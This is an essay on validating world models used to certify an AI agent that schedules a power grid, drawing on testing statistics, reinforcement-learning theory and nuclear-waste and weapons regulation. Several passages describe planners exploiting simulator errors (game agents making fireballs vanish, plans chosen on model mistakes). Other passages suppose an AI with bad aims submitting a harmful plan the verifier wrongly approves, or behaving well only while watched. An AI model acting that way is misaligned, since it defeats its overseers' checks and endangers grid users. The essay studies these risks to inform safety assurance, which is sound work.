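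The 2025 Iberian blackout shows how an event can fall outside everyone's experience. In a briefing on the blackout report, ENTSO-E (2026) called it Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind, involving excessive voltage. Before 2025, a European modeller could not have validated a simulation against a blackout of this type. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that the operators' calculations that morning had found the grid able to survive the loss of any single element. That would be consistent with the models being right about single losses but not having been used to check the combination of events that occurred.

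EPRI, the US Electric Power Research Institute, notes that day-ahead simulations are only as effective as their models and the timeliness of their updates. The night before the blackout, a generator became unavailable and nobody replaced it. As a result, fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for the day of the blackout than for any other day in 2025. Even a well-validated model would have given the wrong answer if it had used the old schedule.

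### How much testing does a rare failure need?

If the regulator could test the world model only in representative conditions, it would not need to extrapolate, but it would still have to work out how many tests would establish $\epsilon$, the chance that the model is wrong at a given step.

Under the bound $(1-\epsilon)^n$ on the probability of $n$ steps without an error, the grid agent's limit requires an $\epsilon$ of at most about 1 in 175 million. The bound assumes that the chance of an error is at most $\epsilon$ at every step, whatever happened before. If $\epsilon$ is only the overall chance at each step, the guaranteed probability is $1-n\epsilon$, which is almost the same for numbers this small. If errors came in clusters, the chance of having any in a given year would be lower. With runs of errors lasting ten half hours each, it would be about a tenth of what the formula allows.

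To show by testing that $\epsilon$ is this small, the team needs a long run without errors. It can be 95% confident that $\epsilon$ is below some value if a run that good would have had at most a 5% chance at that value. So the number of trials $N$ must satisfy

$$(1-\epsilon)^N \le 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N \approx \frac{3}{\epsilon} \approx 525\ \text{million}.$$

At 17,520 trials a year, that takes about 30,000 years. If the model made a single error, the team would need about 47,000 years.

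Ten years without a model error would be an excellent record for a new control system, but it would let the regulator conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of an error in a year is below 26%. Checking the model against old recordings is faster than waiting, but 20 years of archives contain about 350,000 half hours, less than a thousandth of what the team needs, and they date from before the agent took control. The grid would also have to stay the same for 30,000 years for the early trials to remain representative.

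Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the same calculation gives 3 billion hours of testing, or more than 340,000 years. They also examined models that predict reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs, and concluded that these still require too much testing.

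Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a run without failures. If the person starts with no view about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely, then after $t$ years without a failure the chance of surviving another $s$ years is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

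Ten years without a failure therefore give only an even chance of ten more. For a 99.99% chance of getting through the next year, the grid would need 9,999 years of flawless operation. This is shorter than 30,000 years because the question is different, but it is no more practical. Someone who already has strong reasons to expect reliability needs less testing, but then most of their confidence comes from those reasons. For a world model, those reasons would have to come from evidence such as a maturity profile, and no study has established how much confidence a profile deserves.

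Redundancy might reduce the testing needed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail with probability $1/n$, and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability $1/n^2$. Suppose the grid agent has two world models and may act only if its plan is safe in both. If the models fail independently, each could be wrong as often as once in about 13,000 half hours, which would take only a little over two years of flawless trials to show.

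The saving depends entirely on the two models' errors being independent. If the second model were wrong in just 1% of the cases in which the first one was, the two would be wrong together about 130 times as often as the limit allows. Butler and Finelli found that this assumption is the weak point of redundant software, since separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Checking directly that joint errors are rare enough takes the same 525 million trials. Two grid models built from the same utilities' data would hardly be independent, since in 1996 both would have omitted the behaviour of the steam plants.

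The regulator could also count only the errors that cause harm. If one model error in a thousand led to a blackout, the team could tolerate a thousand times as many errors and finish testing in 30 years. This is the most promising way to reduce the testing burden, since most errors on a real grid are harmless. But someone would have to establish the one-in-a-thousand figure, which depends on how the grid behaves near collapse, where measurements are missing. The trials would also have to resemble the agent's own plans, which is doubtful if its search favours plans the model wrongly approves.

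### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, for reasons beyond a shortage of data. The paper uses "verification" to mean showing that a model is true, which differs from how engineers and guaranteed-safe AI use the word.

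Oreskes and colleagues argued that a model can be proved true only if it describes a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where everything relevant is in the premises. Natural systems are open, because some inputs are always unknown and measurements rest on further assumptions. More than one model can also fit the same observations, and a model may fit because its errors cancel out. Agreement with measurements therefore confirms a model only partially, and is weak evidence of what will happen if the system later changes. Oreskes and colleagues thought models were most valuable for exploring questions and challenging existing ideas.

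The 1996 study fits this account fairly well. The last change to the simulation made it match the recordings, but a different mix of motors and other loads might also have matched them, and the two versions could give different predictions for the next disturbance.

Engineers can reply that they never claimed to show that a model is true. Oberkampf and colleagues set aside the philosophical concept of truth and ask whether predictions are accurate enough for the purpose and help people make better decisions. On this view the revised model was a success. Utilities in the west used it as an interim tool, and the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the region's transmission, used the study to choose grid improvements, such as faster switching of voltage-support equipment. Those improvements could be worthwhile even if the model got the details of the next disturbance wrong.

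The reply is convincing for design decisions, where a rough model is better than none and engineers can add margin for its errors. It is less helpful for a guarantee, where "accurate enough" means wrong fewer than 6 times in a billion, including in conditions nobody has measured. Even a regulator who accepts that the model need not be true can still lack evidence that its error rate is that low.

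Dalrymple and colleagues consider a related objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Their first answer is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. This helps with uncertainties the modellers know about. The planners of 1996 would have had to doubt that steam plants would respond, but their database assumed the plants would.

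They also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. But a plan with a 90% chance of success can be dangerous, and a model good enough for that plan could be wrong far more often than the grid limit allows. Even if a capable AI system contained an accurate model, that would not give the regulator one that people can inspect.

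Their last argument is that the objection applies to every approach to safety, because all of them rest on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. This is largely right. Testing the grid agent directly, without a world model, needs the same 30,000 years and just as many assumptions about the future. Outsiders can also challenge assumptions that are written down, as Kosterev and colleagues did once they had the recordings. But writing assumptions down doesn't make them more likely to be true, and the regulator can still choose not to connect the agent to the grid.

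## What changes when an optimiser or an adversary chooses the actions?

The records used to validate a grid model come from schedules that human operators chose. The grid agent would instead search many possible schedules for a cheap one that the verifier approves. Some schedules pass only because the model is wrong about them, and the search will favour these if the same mistake makes them look cheap. A model can therefore be right for almost every half hour that operators scheduled and still often be wrong for those the agent schedules.

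Suppose the model is wrong in 1 of 100 million validation steps, not far short of the 1 in 175 million that the agent's limit requires. All of its errors fall in one unusual situation, say when every battery in a region charges at once while a major line is out for repair. This situation makes up 1 in 10 million half hours, and the model is wrong in 10% of them, which gives the overall rate:

$$10^{-7} \times 10^{-1} = 10^{-8}.$$

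Operators would meet the situation about once in 570 years, so a 20-year archive has less than a 4% chance of containing it. But if the model makes the situation look cheap, the agent could bring it about every half hour, and the model would make about 1,752 errors a year. Even if the agent brought it about only once a month, the model would make more than one error a year. The validation figure would still be correct for the half hours in which operators choose the actions.

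### The simulation lemma

The standard theorem on the gap between a model's predictions and reality is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare what one policy achieves in the real environment with what it achieves in the model. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. The policy's value $V$ is the expected total. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over every state and action. If the model has the rewards right, then

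$$|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{model}}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is squared because the model can err at each of those steps, and each error can eliminate all the remaining reward.

With a horizon of 100 steps and an error of 1% per step, the bound is 99. The highest possible value is 100, so this is a vacuous bound, one so wide that it rules out nothing useful. Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof counts the same misplaced probability again and again. Their corrected bound is

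$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)},$$

which gives about 50. They also construct a pair of environments with exactly this gap, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the model. An error of 1% per step really can halve what a policy achieves.

The grid regulator needs only the version for a fixed number of steps. According to *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), the probability of any outcome after $n$ steps differs between the model and reality by at most $\min\{1, n\delta\}$. For a year of half-hour steps and a $\delta$ of 1 in 175 million, that is 1 in 10,000, the same as the $(1-\epsilon)^n$ bound gave. This limit would hold whatever schedules the agent chose.

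$\delta$ is the worst error over all states and actions, while validation measures the average error. In the battery example the average is 1 in 100 million, but $\delta$ is at least 10%, so the bound on the difference is 1 and the lemma gives no useful guarantee. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that uses the average error on the data, plus a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

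### How far the agent strays from the data

Researchers who train AI systems on past records, without letting them experiment, measure this difference with the concentrability coefficient. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it as the smallest number $C^\pi$ for which

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

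Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the data contain that pair. The model's average error under the policy is at most $C^\pi$ times its average error on the data. An agent that always seeks out the battery situation has a $C^\pi$ of at least 10 million, and 10 million times the average error on the data, 1 in 100 million, is the 10% error rate from the example.

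Even a modest coefficient greatly increases the testing required. If the agent visits some conditions ten times as often as the operators did, and nobody knows where the model's errors lie, the average error must be ten times smaller to give the same assurance, so the 30,000 years of flawless trials become 300,000. If the agent does something that the data never contain, the coefficient is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that data alone cannot then support reliable improvement on past practice.

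The coefficient can also overstate the danger, because an agent may spend its time in unusual conditions where the model is accurate. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a version that compares the model's error under the policy with its error under the data. This is closer to what a regulator wants, but calculating it requires knowing the true dynamics. Even the simpler coefficient depends on where the agent would take the real grid, which the team can only predict with the model before deployment.

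The team might try to judge the agent from the operators' records without a model. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the basic method, which gives more weight to recorded sequences that the agent would have been more likely than the operators to produce. The estimate is correct on average if the operators sometimes took every action the agent would take. But the weights multiply at each step. If the agent can be twice as likely as the operators to take a given action, the weight on a single day of 48 decisions can reach $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion, and the amount of data needed for the guarantee grows in proportion.

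Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Other methods avoid it by exploiting the fact that many different sequences pass through the same states, but the data still have to cover the states and actions that the agent visits. If operators always follow the same procedure, the data don't show what would have happened under the alternatives.

### Accidental and deliberate selection

A search can favour a model's errors even if it is not designed to exploit them. Suppose 1,000 schedules would all cost the same, and the model's estimates of their cost contain random, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £10,000. The schedule with the lowest estimate will, on average, cost about £32,000 more than estimated. This underestimate grows as the search covers more schedules, reaching about £49,000 for a million. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.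 A test on randomly chosen schedules would find no bias.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. The 1996 model of the western American grid, for example, overstated the response of steam plants. An agent that minimised cost with that model could count those plants as free backup and pay for less backup of other kinds. The verifier would approve the plan because it uses the same model.

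An adversary selects errors on purpose. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate accidental failures from attacks because the two call for different evidence. They want anyone who claims that a system resists attack to state the adversary's aims, access, knowledge and budget, and whether the adversary can adapt. They do not accept evidence that a system withstands random corruption as evidence that it withstands an adaptive adversary. A defence that survives one fixed attack may also fail against someone who knows how it works.

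A grid regulator can't count on most model errors being harmless when an attacker chooses the actions, because the attacker would look for the errors that cause blackouts. Most errors can still be harmless under the optimiser's curse, since an error that makes a schedule look cheap need not cause a blackout.

The AI system under test could also be the adversary. One reason to want a guarantee is that people may not be sure what a powerful AI system is aiming at. If its aims were bad, it could search the world model for a harmful plan that the model wrongly classifies as safe, and submit only that one, without having to defeat the proof. The regulator would therefore need the maximum coefficient over every policy the system might follow, rather than the coefficient for one known policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that limiting this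 maximum requires highly exploratory data, which no operator will collect by running a power grid close to a blackout.

### How agents exploited a learned simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, using 10,000 games played with random moves. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation, scoring it by how many time steps it survived. In early experiments the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither was possible in the real game.

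Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the simulator was with a setting called temperature. The table gives average scores.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random scored 210 in the real game, slightly better than the agents with almost perfect simulated scores. Adding randomness to the simulator made its flaws harder to exploit, but with too much randomness the agent learned less. The researchers found the best setting by playing the real game 100 times at each one, but a grid operator can't run such trials on the real grid.

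In 2020 two methods, MOPO and MOReL, addressed the same problem by making the planner pessimistic. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. MOReL sends the simulated agent to an inescapable bad state whenever it tries something the model can't predict reliably. Both discourage plans that stray from the data. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) guarantees that a policy learned with this kind of approach performs comparably to any policy the data cover. The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics are among the candidate models, which is the assumption a grid regulator would most want to check.

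Pessimism also needs reliable estimates of the model's uncertainty. Wang and colleagues cite a later method, COMBO, whose developers found settings where explicit uncertainty estimates were poor enough to hurt performance.

### Recent results on planning in learned world models

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran planners on three published world models that predict what a robot or simulated agent will see next. Each planner samples hundreds of action sequences, keeps those whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal, and repeats. After each round, Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan in the true simulator.

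On a task that involves moving through a door in a wall, the plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 planning rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's estimate of the remaining distance to the goal kept falling. The planner had found good plans and then replaced them with worse ones that the model rated better. At round 10, about 85% of a predicted difference between two candidate plans carried over to their true results. At round 20 only 44% did, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

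They repeated the test for 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Two of those six had no such failures, but they had only 46 and 50 solved problems, so their true failure rates could still be as high as about 6%. Nothing in the model's own output showed when long search had gone wrong.

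Tian and colleagues tried to detect the bad plans from the model's predictions. On the wall task, the predicted distance to the goal separated bad plans from good ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. Measures of how unfamiliar the predicted outcome looked scored between 0.47 and 0.56. The planner had selected predictions that looked successful, and these also looked like ordinary data. Restricting actions to the range of the training data helped on the wall task but left the failure rate on a cube-moving task at 16%, because each action was normal there and only the combination was unusual.

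Tian and colleagues traced the wall failures to position labels in the training data that recorded half the distance the agent moved in the images. The model's validation error was normal, so a validation team would have had no reason to look further, but the planner relied heavily on the mistake. When they retrained the model on corrected labels, success rose from 39% to 82%. Without correcting the labels, they reached 76% by checking whether each plan's actions agreed with the motion the model predicted. A penalty on disagreement between five models, similar to the pessimistic methods, reached 61%.

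In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner was trained inside a fixed world model that sometimes predicted a successful grip when the robot had missed the object. Better search cannot correct the model's errors, so the researchers collected the failures, retrained the model on them and retrained the planner. In the hardest of four settings, the success rate rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. The researchers say it is still unknown when the planner will start exploiting the model's errors again.

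There is also evidence on the other side. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether a planner that follows the model's gradients, and so optimises more directly, would exploit the model's errors more than one that samples plans at random. The type of search made little difference for 10-step plans, where every planner predicted between 2.05 and 2.19 units more reward than it received. For 30-step plans, the gap was between 2.41 and 2.56. This overestimate was partly due to how the researchers had trained the model to estimate value.

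These are small simulated tasks, and the researchers counted ordinary failures, not disasters, so the results can't supply an error rate for a grid. But they are direct evidence that a model with a normal validation score can have a high error rate on the plans that a search selects. Wang and colleagues reach the same view from the wider literature and write that safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone". They also note that a model whose stated confidence is right on average may still be overconfident about the plans a planner picks. Few of the studies they cite follow an error from a prediction to a harmful outcome, so it is unknown how often such errors cause harm in deployed systems.

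### Can a good enough model avoid the problem?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a result about systems with finitely many states and actions. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy, then any model whose ranking of policies differs from the true one must rank some worse policy above a better one. A model therefore can't err only by treating unequal policies as equal, unless it ranks all policies as equal, which makes it useless for planning. The result holds even among nearly optimal policies.

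A model counts as exploitable even if it only misorders two perfectly safe schedules, and the theorem doesn't show that a planner will find the pair. The paper also bounds the size of a reversal. If the effective horizon is $h$ steps and the worst error per step is $\delta$, no reversal exceeds about $h^2\delta$, measured in units of one step's maximum reward. Keeping this bound below one unit when planning 100 steps ahead requires a worst-case error per step below about 1 in 10,000. Here too, this error limit has to hold for every state and action, which average validation error cannot establish.

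### What evidence would fit

The most practical evidence comes from testing the plans the agent selects, because selection makes the model's errors common and therefore easy to find. In the battery example, a team that sampled the operators' half hours at random would need about 10 million of them to encounter the dangerous situation once. If the agent constantly returns to that situation, testing 29 of the agent's own schedules would give the team a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

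The team still needs something to compare the model with. Tian and colleagues could execute every plan in a simulator that was correct by definition. A grid team could check the agent's schedules against a more detailed simulation, but it would miss any error that the two simulations share. Running the schedules on the real grid would reveal those errors but could cause blackouts. The team could also hire people to search for schedules on which the model fails, which is closer to what an adversary would do. Neither exercise gives much assurance about an AI system that behaves well while people are watching it, or that finds the flaw later with more computing power.

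A bound on the model's error for every possible action would be stronger, because it would hold no matter who chooses the action. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that if the model's estimates of all candidate plans are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the selected plan is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. The factor of 2 arises because the model may overrate the selected plan and underrate the best, by up to $\varepsilon$ each. A regulator concerned only with safety needs just the bound on the selected plan's error, so if the verifier puts the blackout risk at $p$, the true risk is at most $p+\varepsilon$.

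Sampling can't establish such a bound without further assumptions, because the error could be large at an untested point. If errors changed smoothly, tests at nearby points would limit them, but a protection relay can change the grid's behaviour abruptly. Physical laws can bound the error for some equipment, and set-valued models aim for a similar guarantee by including everything that might happen. Better training might also reduce the worst error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that the simulation lemma can't be tightened much, so progress has to come from training the model to suit the policies that will use it.

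The remaining option is to restrict the agent. If the agent may visit any condition at most ten times as often as the operators did, the concentrability coefficient can't exceed 10, and the validation data still provide some evidence about the model's accuracy. Robotics researchers use looser restrictions. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) searches near the actions that the robot's existing policy would take, which reduces exploitation without eliminating it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) mostly uses the world model to judge plans proposed by another system and allows only short corrections. For the grid, the restriction would rule out many of the new schedules that make the agent useful. Enforcing it would also require measurements from the real grid, since a flawed model may wrongly predict that the agent is in familiar conditions.

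### Does any maturity rating record this?

None of the PCMM's six elements covers who chooses the actions. The validation element comes closest, because level 3 calls for tests in conditions directly relevant to the application. An assessor could take those conditions to include the schedules that the agent's search would select, but the criteria do not require it. The uncertainty element covers how sensitive the results are to the model's inputs, but a team can measure that for a fixed schedule without checking which schedule the agent would switch to when the inputs change.

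The 2013 version's stricter rule on extrapolation doesn't solve the problem either. If the archive contains one half hour of the battery situation, that situation counts as inside the validation domain, even if the agent visits it 10 million times as often as the operators did. The rule doesn't account for how often the agent will return to a condition in the data.

This evidence fits better in V&V 40, under the factor for how relevant the validation is to the context of use. The grid team could state in the context of use that an optimiser will select the schedules. To meet a high goal for that factor, the team's validation tests would then have to include schedules the optimiser selected.

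Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model from evidence about the plans that people or planners make with it. They propose testing whether a planner seeks out predictions on which the model is uncertain or several models disagree. A maturity profile could include evidence about plans as an extra element. A team might earn a 1 for checking some of the agent's own schedules, a 2 if an independent group had also searched for schedules that the model predicts wrongly, and a 3 for a bound on the model's error for every permitted action.

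Unlike the existing ratings, this one would describe the model and the agent together. With the same world model, a new agent that searched a hundred times as many schedules could have a much higher error rate, so the regulator would need a new rating after every significant change to the agent, its objective or its computing budget.

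## Have regulators certified systems on models that could not be fully tested?

Authorities have several times relied on a model because nobody could test the whole system. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let a nuclear waste repository open based on predictions about the next 10,000 years. The directors of the US weapons laboratories report each year on whether warheads would work, without exploding any. Aircraft and car regulators accept some simulation in place of physical tests. A grid regulator could cite these as precedents, but each decision had support that the grid agent would lack, and a graded rating of the model did not settle any of them.

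### A repository for nuclear waste

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant lies 2,150 feet underground in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The US Department of Energy (DOE) buries rags, tools, sludge and other material there, all contaminated by weapons work with plutonium and similar elements. The salt flows very slowly under pressure and will eventually close around the containers.

EPA's rules limit how much radioactive material may escape in the 10,000 years after disposal. The chance of exceeding the limit must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit must be no more than 1 in 1,000. DOE had to show a "reasonable expectation" of meeting both requirements, which is less than proof. A 1 in 10 chance over 10,000 years averages 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the blackout risk allowed for the grid agent. But a release slightly over the limit would do far less harm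 than a national blackout. DOE also needed its model for only one question, whereas the grid's world model must be used to assess 17,520 plans a year.

EPA gave its reasons for approving the site in *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1998). DOE's prediction came from a performance assessment, a chain of computer models covering the salt, the groundwater, the gas that decaying waste gives off, and people who might accidentally drill into the repository. DOE started from 1,200 features, events and processes that might matter, then dropped any that were very unlikely, would do little harm or that the rules excluded. The resulting models used almost 1,600 parameters.

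DOE drew values for the uncertain parameters at random from plausible ranges. Each of 300 draws produced a curve giving the probability of exceeding each size of release, and the mean of the curves had to satisfy both limits with 95% confidence.

Researchers could test many of the pieces. They measured how easily fluid passes through compacted salt, including in a large field test, and made samples simulating decayed waste to find out how porous it would be. Nobody could observe a sealed repository for 10,000 years, so DOE had to extrapolate how the pieces would behave and interact over that time.

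The groundwater calculation shows how it justified one such extrapolation. Contaminated brine might reach the Culebra, a water-bearing layer of rock above the salt, and carry dissolved plutonium away from the site. Some of the plutonium would stick to the rock. In the simplest model, it then moves more slowly than the water by a factor of

$$R = 1 + \frac{\rho}{\phi}K_d,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the rock, $\phi$ is the share of its volume that is pore space, and $K_d$ measures how strongly the plutonium sticks, in millilitres per gram. For a rock with a density of 2.4 grams per millilitre and 15% pore space, a $K_d$ of 3 slows the plutonium by a factor of 49. DOE calculated that 3 was enough to meet the limits even with every other factor at its least favourable value. Its later experiments with columns of rock typically gave more than 100. Commenters objected that laboratory samples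 might not behave like the rock underground, which is a fair point, but the samples would have to mislead by a factor of more than 30 before it changed the decision.

### How EPA checked the prediction

EPA reviewed 465 of the parameters in detail, questioned 58, and found that 27 of those could change the results significantly. DOE supplied better evidence for some, and EPA made it rerun the whole assessment with values EPA selected for the rest. The average releases roughly tripled but stayed below a tenth of the limits. Fewer than 10% of the 300 curves exceeded the release limit, and none exceeded ten times the limit.

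One of the disputed parameters was the chance that a driller would hit a pocket of pressurised brine beneath the repository. The brine could rise into the waste and dissolve some of it, and a later borehole could bring the contaminated brine to the surface. DOE had used a range of 25% to 62% in a 1992 draft but put the chance at 8% in its application. EPA thought 8% was too low and required a range from 1% to 60%. Some commenters wanted 60% or 100%. One of them submitted a calculation in which a chance of 100% made no significant difference to the average result.

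The regulator could accept its ignorance about the brine because the answer hardly depended on the brine. Grid models are more sensitive to their assumptions. In simulations of the 1996 break-up, changing a handful of assumptions determined whether the grid stayed stable.

DOE also used a model that an independent review panel rejected as inadequate. The model was meant to predict how much solid waste would be pushed up a borehole by gas pressure, but the panel found that it left out some of the ways this could happen. DOE then built a more realistic model and ran more experiments. The original model always predicted larger releases than the new one, so the panel and EPA accepted the original figures as conservative. EPA still agreed that the original model did not adequately represent the future repository.

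A maturity profile would presumably have given this model a low rating for physics. The certification went ahead anyway because DOE had evidence about which way the model erred. The engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia also believed that their formula overpredicted, but their evidence came from debris one four-hundredth the size of the piece that hit the shuttle. DOE compared its two models on the repository itself. The two models could still share a mistake, but that is a much smaller weakness than relying on tests with such small debris.

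### Fitting the repository to the model

EPA's rules also did not require DOE to make some predictions that nobody could make. For example, DOE had to assume that future drillers would use the methods that were normal in the region when it applied for certification. According to a technical report submitted by a commenter, drillers who used air instead of mud could bring up much more waste. EPA replied that DOE could leave out air drilling because it was not current practice there. EPA also modelled air drilling and found that the releases were within the range DOE had already calculated for mud.

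Nobody can validate a model of how people will drill in the year 7000, so EPA chose and published an assumption that drilling would stay the same. Its certificate therefore depends partly on that assumption. A grid regulator could similarly accept a guarantee that holds if car owners keep their present habits. But those habits could change within a year of the agent's deployment, and a change could matter immediately.

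EPA then attached conditions to keep the repository consistent with the model. DOE had offered four designs for the barriers between groups of waste-filled rooms, and EPA required the most robust. It also required the concrete to be mixed with brine, so that its permeability would be closer to the values in the assessment. The prediction covered only waste within certain limits, so EPA allowed waste only from sites whose controls it had approved, which at first meant certain waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Other provisions, such as monitoring, markers to warn future societies, and engineered barriers, didn't depend on the model being right. As one such barrier, DOE planned to pack magnesium oxide around the drums to make plutonium less soluble. Peake, Ghose and colleagues write in *Observations From The Certification And Oversight Of The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* that performance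 assessments determine compliance only "in part".

This approach would help with the grid. A regulator could require every large battery and solar farm to respond to falling frequency as the model assumes, and inspect them to make sure. The steam plants of 1996 would have failed such an inspection. But a regulator could not make the weather behave as the model assumes, and could do little to make people do so.

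Some opponents of the repository also pointed to karst, rock that water has dissolved into channels and cavities, in a layer above the salt. They feared that fresh water from there would run down the shafts and dissolve the salt that seals them. EPA answered that the water would first have to get through or around 490 feet of concrete, asphalt and clay, and would then need somewhere to go. Other opponents wanted worst-case values throughout. EPA refused because the rules called for a reasonable assessment with some conservative assumptions. Supporters argued that the waste was more dangerous in its existing stores above ground, but EPA declined to weigh this because Congress had asked it only whether the site complied.

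That last argument points to a real difference from the grid, whatever its legal relevance, because the waste already existed and had to be kept somewhere, while nobody has to switch on the grid agent.

The repository received its first waste in March 1999. Congress requires EPA to reconsider the certificate every five years, and the agency renewed it in 2006 and 2010. In its recertification on DOE's 2019 application, EPA had to address DOE's decision to abandon panel closures in the southern part of the repository. The model approved in 1998 therefore needed revision because the site's operators had changed their plans, even though the rock hadn't changed.

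In February 2014 a drum burst underground and released plutonium and americium, a little of which reached the surface. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with an organic absorbent that reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. The plant stopped accepting waste for almost three years. The long-term model covers only the period after disposal, so this operating accident doesn't count against its 10,000-year prediction. But it does show how an assumption behind a model can fail. Los Alamos was the first site whose quality controls EPA approved, yet sixteen years later it shipped a drum that broke the plant's rules on what waste to accept.

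The repository's record since 1999 does not support the prediction either, because the 10,000 years do not begin until the repository closes, and it is still open.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States began a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992, after conducting more than a thousand. The weapons it kept were ageing, and some parts would need replacing, so the laboratories needed another way to judge whether the weapons would still work. In 2001 they began developing a method called "quantification of margins and uncertainties" (QMU). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2006 that the agency in charge had endorsed QMU as its principal method.

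Each year the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories write to the Secretary of Energy, according to the National Academies. They say whether they judge the nuclear weapons to be safe, reliable and effective, and whether they think nuclear tests need to resume in the following year. Models contribute to that judgement but don't replace it. If the directors lose confidence, they can ask for a test to check the model, an option the grid regulator would not have.

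Eardley (2005), reporting for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, explains QMU in terms of performance "gates", which are conditions that the weapon must meet at critical stages. For instance, the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin $M$ is the distance between the best estimate and the minimum needed, and $U$ is the uncertainty about that distance. The larger $M/U$ is, the more confident the assessors can be.

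The same calculation works for the grid. In Britain, equipment starts to disconnect customers automatically if the frequency falls from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8. Suppose the model predicts that the frequency will fall no lower than 49.2 after the loss of a large generator. The margin is then 0.4 hertz, and if the uncertainty is 0.1 hertz, the ratio is 4. If $U$ is a standard deviation and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the frequency will reach 48.8 is about 1 in 32,000. Reducing that to 1 in 175 million would require a ratio of about 5.7, or an uncertainty of no more than 0.07 hertz.

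Those probabilities depend heavily on the normal distribution. If the mean and standard deviation are right but nothing is known about the shape of the distribution, the strongest general bound is

$$P \le \frac{1}{1+(M/U)^2},$$

which for a ratio of 4 gives 1 in 17. The ratio is still more useful to a regulator than a maturity rating, because it compares the model's likely error with the error that would matter. Turning it into a very small probability requires knowledge of rare errors, which is the knowledge a grid team lacks.

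The National Research Council reviewed QMU in *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). Its committee called it a "sound and valuable framework" for judging how much confidence the nuclear stockpile deserves.

The committee noted that QMU organises tools the laboratories already had. Sandia, where the PCMM originated, told the committee that much work remained on the uncertainties. One senior manager there called uncertainty quantification "a goal at this point, not a reality", according to the National Academies. GAO had already recommended that the three laboratories agree on one technical approach. So for years the laboratories used the ratio of margin to uncertainty while they were still working out how to calculate the uncertainty.

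The old tests probably mattered more than the method. The Council studied them separately in *Review of the DOE National Security Labs' Use of Archival Nuclear Test Data* (2009). A modeller who changes a program can run it on weapons that exploded decades ago and compare the results with the measurements. The check is imperfect because a program with enough adjustable parameters can match old tests for the wrong reasons. But the measurements come from complete weapons under the conditions of use, and a grid model has no equivalent data for blackouts. The annual assessment is also narrow, since the directors have to judge whether age and repairs have moved a weapon too far from a design that worked.

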